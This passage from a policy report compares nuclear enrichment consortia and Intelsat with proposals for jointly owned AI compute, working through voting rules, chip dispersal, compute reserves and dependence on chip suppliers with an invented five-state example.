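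The partnership would start far behind. According to a chart in the proposal, the six G7 members other than the United States together had only 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, about 7% of the American total. The proposal projects that the cost of a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028. It relies on five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and on better methods to make up for a smaller budget. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as evidence that a developer can come close to the leaders while spending less.

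Joint ownership would protect members from a host or a large partner, but not from their supplier. The authors accept that, in practice, the chips would come from American companies. Members would therefore be in a weaker position than Areva, which owned half of the company that made its sealed centrifuges.

### How voting worked in Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most detailed voting rules. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. The United States already had the technology and money to build one alone, but it chose a joint project mainly to gain influence in developing countries and win a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building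 a private monopoly that would serve mostly rich countries.

COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the satellite system. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. They earned a return on their investment and got free access to inventions and technical data, a far more generous right than anything Eurodif or Angarsk offered.

Votes depended on each country's expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which increased the American share to 60.1%. That share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts,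 the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The Americans accepted that these terms were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans accepted a weak position at the start in exchange for a promise of new negotiations. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes, and COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 after competition had cut into its business.

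Intelsat's smaller partners had less power than those in the nuclear consortium Urenco, where each government had a veto, but they could gain power over time. Eurodif's partners had no comparable promise, and the Dutch lost influence over Urenco's supply to Brazil once they had voted.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty based on this history, which it describes as unfinished. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations without its approval.

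The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority.

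The table compares the two systems, assuming that all shares carry votes.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% | 52% |
| Extra votes the United States needs for major decisions | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| Votes that others need to block one | More than 27.4% | More than 33.3% |
| Share of all non-American votes this represents | 69% | 69% |

The other eight founders, with 15%, therefore could not block a major decision on their own. Share purchases by companies could weaken the limit further. If companies bought all 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone as well.

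The main text of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, whatever their shares, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out. Under this rule, any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, and New Zealand's vote would count as much as that of the United States. Whether the smaller founders have real power depends almost entirely on the rule.

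Forethought proposes safeguards beyond voting rules to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If each leader could use the switches alone, they would be a stronger veto than anything in the voting rules. The encryption would offer the least protection while a model was running, because the chips need the weights in usable form.

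Countries that stay outside but follow the training limits would get cheap, restricted access to the models and some of the profits. Countries that break the limits would lose all AI-related trade.

It is uncertain whether the United States would accept even these terms. Forethought notes that the United States gave up long-term control of Intelsat partly because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it has less reason to make a similar concession. But it depends on its allies for AI chips, as it did not for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power.

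### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

One objection to nuclear comparisons is that AI is much more widely used. Forethought chose Intelsat as a model over the Manhattan Project and CERN because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology. Abecassis and colleagues argue that advanced models may support much of the economy, so a country denied access to them could lose far more than one denied an enrichment plant.

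This is a serious objection to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The enrichment suppliers made similar offers between 2003 and 2010, and many developing countries refused to give up a technology that few of them planned to use. They would probably object more strongly to losing chips they need now. Belfield replies that his agency, like the IAEA, would promote access as well as check compliance. Countries that accepted the rules could buy chips, though the countries that already make chips would have great influence over the rules.

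The objection is weaker against the nuclear consortia, which are jointly owned commercial businesses. Even so, proposals for joint AI projects have mostly used joint projects in satellites, particle physics and fighter aircraft as models, rather than jointly owned enrichment plants.

Limits on compute also become outdated. The work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium to a given level never changes, but better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. The proposed limits already vary widely. Forethought's is a thousand times MAGIC's. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times MAGIC's limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, bringing more developers under the ban. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may only delay the spread of a capability, and argue that governments should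 use the time to prepare. Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if developers could train leading models without huge clusters.

The other common worry is speed, because governments took decades, and several crises, to build the nuclear system. Intelsat was quicker, as its founders signed their first agreement only two years after the American law that authorised it. Small nuclear partnerships could also be quick. The Treaty of Almelo, for example, took less than two years to negotiate. Persuading most of the world to accept common nuclear rules was slow, and MAGIC and the Secure Chips Agreement would both need similarly wide acceptance.

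## Applying the nuclear arrangements to AI compute

Suppose five states buy 100,000 AI chips together. State A pays 40% of the cost, B pays 20%, C and D pay 15% each, and E pays 10%. Each may use the chips in proportion to its payment. All figures about these states, here and below, are invented. With this example, we can test the nuclear arrangements one at a time: Urenco's equal votes, Eurodif's shared output, ETC's sealed machines, the IAEA's reserve, and the 1946 plan to spread plants among host countries.

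### Equal shares and unanimity

In an exact copy of Urenco, each state would pay 20%, so A would have to give up half its stake and E would have to pay twice as much. The five states would more likely keep their unequal shares and copy only Urenco's unanimity rule. Eurodif and Angarsk instead weighted votes by shareholding. Their voting thresholds are not public, so the table uses the thresholds in general French and Russian company law.

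| Arrangement and matter | Who can decide | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco: listed matters (unanimity) | All five together | Any one state |
| Eurodif and Angarsk: ordinary business (more than half) | A with B, C or D; or the other four together | A with any other state; or B, C and D together |
| Eurodif: changing the statutes (two-thirds) | A and B with any other; or A, C and D | A alone; B with C or D; or C, D and E together |
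| Angarsk: changing the charter (three-quarters) | A and B with C or D; or all except B | A alone; B with any other; or C and D together |

If votes are proportional to shares, the other four shareholders can outvote A on ordinary business only if they all agree, and A alone can block a change to the company's rules. E can block a decision alone only if decisions must be unanimous.

A could also get a majority of the votes without buying more shares, as France did at Eurodif by sharing a holding company with Iran. If A put 22.5 points of its stake into a joint company with D's 15, A would own 60% of that company and could cast all of the company's votes. With its remaining shares, A would then control 55% of the total vote. Russia planned to keep more than half the shares at Angarsk whoever else joined, so copying that arrangement would give A control of ordinary business from the start.

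Shares can also shift after the founding. According to Genton (1980), *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, a report to the French Senate, Italy cut its stake from 25% to 16.25% because reactor delays had left it with more enrichment than it could use. France's direct holding rose by about as much. Including its part of the company it shared with Iran, France then owned 51.53% of Eurodif. In the example, A would reach exactly half if it bought E's shares. Urenco's partners prevent such shifts by requiring their Joint Committee to approve any change of owner, and the five states could adopt that rule even if they wanted unanimity on little else.

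They would have good reason to keep the list short, because delay does more harm when the equipment ages quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that opening a year late would cost about $543 million, more than 5% of its lifetime value. Governments that want computing for security may care less about lost profit, but they would still fall behind. Urenco's partners took 30 months to settle the terms of the Brazil sale. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates for new chips, a cluster that waited that long for a vote would open with about a tenth of its intended share of world capacity.

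The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" is an example of slow joint action. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. Permits, electricity and money probably explain more of this difference in speed than voting rules do.

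Some decisions would still justify a veto, above all the release of model weights. The Dutch voted for the Brazil sale too early but could still bargain before any uranium was shipped, whereas a later vote cannot bring back weights that a member has already copied. Britain's plan for military fuel suggests that a member's own military use should also be subject to a veto.

### Output without technology

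Eurodif divided its output by shareholding, and Genton calculated France's 1982 entitlement at about 5.6 million of the plant's 10.8 million SWU. Computing time is easier to divide. E could have 10,000 chips all year, or all 100,000 for about 36 days. Its engineers could use them from their own country, so nothing would have to cross a transit state by rail.

A member of a shared computing facility could not save unused computing time, whereas a power company can keep spare fuel for years. A member that had bought too large a share, as Italy had at Eurodif, would lose money every day unless it could sell its unused time to others.

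A cut-off of AI compute would also take effect at once, whereas Iran's twelve-year dispute with Eurodif never stopped an Iranian reactor. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and other online services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put sanctions on it. Indian law did not require the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days of Nayara going to court in Delhi. A refinery can survive a week without email, but a hospital system or tax office that ran on a partner's models might not cope as well, and its government would have to concede something or find another supplier within hours.

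Members could protect themselves by taking the model weights and running them on their own machines. No host could then take the weights back, but the consortium would lose control over how members used them. Eurodif's rules could separate output from technology because a reactor owner could not learn to enrich uranium by burning the fuel. Model weights are partly output and partly technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

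A member with the weights would still not know how to train the next model, and might not have the chips. Gomes makes a similar point about poorer countries, which can download models cheaply but cannot build their own. So the consortium could keep its training methods secret while giving away its finished models. For each model, the five would have to choose between making members independent and controlling misuse. Nuclear partners never faced that choice, because nuclear fuel, unlike model weights, gets used up.

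### Sealed machines

AI chips reach buyers as sealed products, and a company can program an Nvidia chip without knowing how to make one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia dominates design and TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, depends on machines from ASML. The five states would therefore receive their chips as black boxes, whether or not they chose that arrangement.

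The five would lack the protections that came with ETC's centrifuges. The Treaty of Cardiff gave Urenco and Areva a right to the machines they needed. Nvidia owes its customers only what is in their contracts, and the US government can refuse an export licence. To copy the ETC arrangement, the five would need a promise of future deliveries from both Nvidia and the US government.

Sealing is also a poor fit for AI compute, because ETC's casings hide the design of a centrifuge, while a compute consortium would mostly want to hide model weights from the people running the building. Chipmakers sell features that keep data encrypted while a chip works on it. Gomes wants chips that can also prove what software they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such techniques, concludes that on-chip metering, hardware enforcement and cryptographic proof of what someone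 trained do not yet exist "at governance grade". For now, members would have to trust the operator's staff and the host country's police.

The harder problem is checking what members do with the chips. An inspector who takes surface samples at an enrichment plant can detect undeclared enrichment while learning little about the customers. AI chips are harder to monitor because the same chips can train a weather model or a tool for breaking into computers. Some dangerous uses, such as removing a model's safeguards, also take so little computing that nobody would notice them in the usage records of a 100,000-chip cluster. Partners could look at what each member runs, but most governments would refuse because that would expose their confidential work.

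Counting the chips themselves is easier, although they are small and valuable enough to smuggle. American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Someone checking serial numbers in a jointly owned data centre would notice missing chips, just as nuclear inspectors notice missing cylinders.

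### What a compute reserve would have to promise

Governments could also set up a compute reserve on the model of the IAEA's fuel bank, for states whose suppliers had cut them off for political reasons. (This is not the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe, which would ration chips.)

Suppose E rents 5,000 chips from a foreign cloud company, and that company's government orders it to cut E off. The IAEA bank can take months to deliver because a reactor can keep running on the fuel already in its core, but a compute reserve would have to take over within hours or days. The reserve would also need chips and software that run E's programs, and E would need its own up-to-date copy of its data and models. Without these, E could not use the reserve, just as a country cannot use the bank's enriched uranium until someone makes it into fuel rods.

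The promise would also have to last a long time. If no other company would serve E, it would need the reserve until it had built its own data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening one takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most of the countries they studied.

Buying and storing chips would be a poor way to do this. Gomes cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which estimated that hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year. At that rate, $100 million of stored chips would do the same work after three years as $34 million of new ones. The IAEA's uranium, by contrast, has gained value in storage.

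A better reserve would consist of chips already in use. Each of the five could pledge 10% of its computing time, rent that time cheaply to users who accept interruption, and take it back in an emergency. That would free 10,000 chips, twice what E needs. The idea has a nuclear precedent in Ruchkin (2007), *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply*, which suggested that the Angarsk centre could act as a "physical or virtual" back-up supplier, with governments and sponsors, not shareholders, paying the extra cost.

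Members would still own the capacity they pledged, so any of them could refuse to provide it when it was needed. If the pledges were spread over several countries, a refusal by A would remove 4,000 of the 10,000 chips and leave E with enough. Hosts could also cut the power, and network companies could block the connection. The chips' maker could withhold software updates, and its government could restrict who uses the chips through its export licences. If that government had already cut E off from the market, it could block E's access to the reserve too, leaving E only chips whose supplier did not object.

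Deciding who qualifies would be harder than it is for the IAEA. Its director general can look at the latest safeguards report, but no comparable body certifies that a state has not misused its computing. An official who released computing on personal judgment would face accusations of bias. If the members voted on each request instead, E would have to ask some of the governments it was quarrelling with for help.

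Demand for a compute reserve might be higher than for the fuel bank, which nobody has used. Power companies can buy enrichment from several competing countries. According to a 2024 count cited by Gomes, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips, and almost half of those centres were in the United States and China. American companies run many of the others. A country in a dispute with the United States could lose access to most of the market in a day. Such a country is the most likely to need a reserve, but also the least likely to get one built with American chips.

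### Spreading the chips among hosts

To test the 1946 dispersal rule, suppose country A seizes all the jointly owned chips it hosts, and its partners cut off its access to the rest.

| Chips on A's territory | A's computing before | A's computing after | Left for the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 40,000 chips | 100,000 chips | None |
| 40,000 (40%) | 40,000 chips | 40,000 chips | 60,000 chips |
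| 20,000 (20%) | 40,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 80,000 chips |

By seizing the chips it hosts, A would end up with two and a half times its computing if it hosted all of them, the same amount if it hosted 40%, and half as much if it hosted 20%. A state gains from a seizure only when it hosts a larger share of the chips than it is entitled to use. Because the shares add up to 100%, if A hosts less than its share, another member must host more. An equal split of 20,000 chips each would let E double its computing by seizing its site. Only a split that matches the ownership shares removes this incentive for every member.

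This rule works better for chips than for uranium in one way. A government that seized an enrichment plant in 1946 could have used it to build bombs, and even a few would have mattered if its neighbours had more. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI grows gradually with performance, so a host left with a fifth of the consortium's chips would be weaker than its former partners. That might change if a future system gave its first owner a lasting lead.

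The rule fails for model weights. If every site holds a copy of the model to serve local users, a host that seizes one site has the whole model. Dividing the encryption keys, as Forethought proposes, would protect stored copies better than running ones.

Spreading the chips across countries also makes it harder to train one model on all of them, because links between countries are slower than those inside a building. If there were five sites, each could still serve users well.

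The founders may not be able to choose the sites freely. Genton told the Senate that the Belgian and Italian sites for Eurodif were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and that Italy had offered larger tax breaks. France won by using the full influence of its atomic energy agency, which had proposed the project and owned the process. About 75% of the spending on the plant went to French companies. Another benefit Genton listed was that France avoided the political risks of depending on a foreign plant, risks that the other partners took on. A member that supplies the chips could likewise insist on hosting them.

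Some governments already protect data abroad by treaty. Estonia keeps copies of state records in Luxembourg in a "digital embassy" with legal immunity much like that of the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, written for the World Economic Forum, propose extending this idea to AI computing. They advise governments to settle in advance whose law applies in an emergency, who may enter the building, and how a customer can leave. Immunity would make a seizure illegal, but it would not oblige the host to supply the electricity that a data centre constantly needs.

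### If the chip supplier stops deliveries

Now suppose A supplies the chips and, after a quarrel, refuses to send more. The consortium starts with 1% of world capacity. The table assumes that 5% of the consortium's chips fail each year and that world capacity keeps doubling every nine months.

| Years without deliveries | Working chips | World capacity, compared with the start | Consortium's share |
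|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 2.5 times | 0.38% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 6.3 times | 0.14% |
| 3 | 86,000 | 16 times | 0.05% |

After three years, the members would still have most of their chips but only about a twentieth of their original share of world capacity. The failure rate hardly matters, because the share would fall to 0.06% even if no chip broke. If the growth in world capacity slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the share would still fall steeply, to about 0.2% after three years.

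How much this harms the members depends on what they want. They could no longer train models to compete with the leaders, but they might be fine for everyday uses, because better software gets more out of old chips. Gomes again cites the AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of late 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A consortium with old chips could run better models every year, provided that someone gave it access to them.

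A state that supplies AI chips can do most of the damage of seizing a shared data center by withholding new chips, without sending in police or casting a vote. A centrifuge supplier has much less power over its customers, because an enrichment plant that got no new machines would keep making the same amount of fuel for decades.

Chip ageing also limits what a host can gain by seizing the chips. If B hosted all the chips and seized them, it would immediately have five times its previous computing capacity. A would then stop deliveries, and within two years B's 90,000 remaining chips would be a smaller share of the world's capacity than its old 20,000 had been. If A were both host and supplier, it could keep all the chips and continue buying new ones.

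### The case for the nuclear models

The best argument for shared custody is that computing, unlike uranium, is a service that the owners have to keep providing. Urenco's partners argued for years over Brazil's plutonium partly because they could not take the fuel back once Brazil had it. A compute consortium could stop serving a member as soon as it caught that member breaking the rules. Members that cannot make chips would also lose by leaving, because what they took would soon be out of date. Most partners would therefore have a continuing reason to cooperate, and the treaty would not have to rely only on courts and penalties.

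No single country controls the whole supply chain, which gives partners such as the Netherlands some bargaining power. Belfield expects the United States and its allies to tighten export controls in the coming years anyway, and thinks this "chokehold on compute" could later support an international agency.

Supporters can draw on the nuclear arrangements without believing that chips resemble uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of their uses of the analogy did not depend on the technologies being alike. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also useful. Urenco and Eurodif are among the few cases in which governments jointly owned a dangerous technology for decades, so their disputes are better evidence about shared custody than an untested design.

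### The case against them

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel and argues that such a cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but AI has no equivalent. Smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. If free models are good enough for most business, criminal and military work, few states will accept joint rules in return for access to chips.

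The contrast with uranium is overstated. Many countries mine uranium, and Khan got past the controls on enrichment, but those controls still slowed the spread of the technology, which is roughly what Sastry and colleagues expect from controls on chips. The argument is also about keeping technology away from people, whereas five states that pool their money to get computing do not need a monopoly and would be better off if more companies made chips.

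Model theft is a particular problem for any plan that relies on shared custody of compute to prevent misuse. Even if the five partners guarded every chip perfectly, they could lose control of their model through one copied file, which a thief could use the same day on rented machines.

The other serious weakness is dependence on the chip supplier, which votes do not fix. Urenco's founders each brought a centrifuge, so each could threaten to go on without the others. Four of the five states in the example would bring only money, like Eurodif's foreign partners. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, studied why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and concluded that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The four partners without chips could ask for a right to new machines like the one in the Treaty of Cardiff, but they would need something the supplier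 wanted in return, as the Dutch have with ASML.
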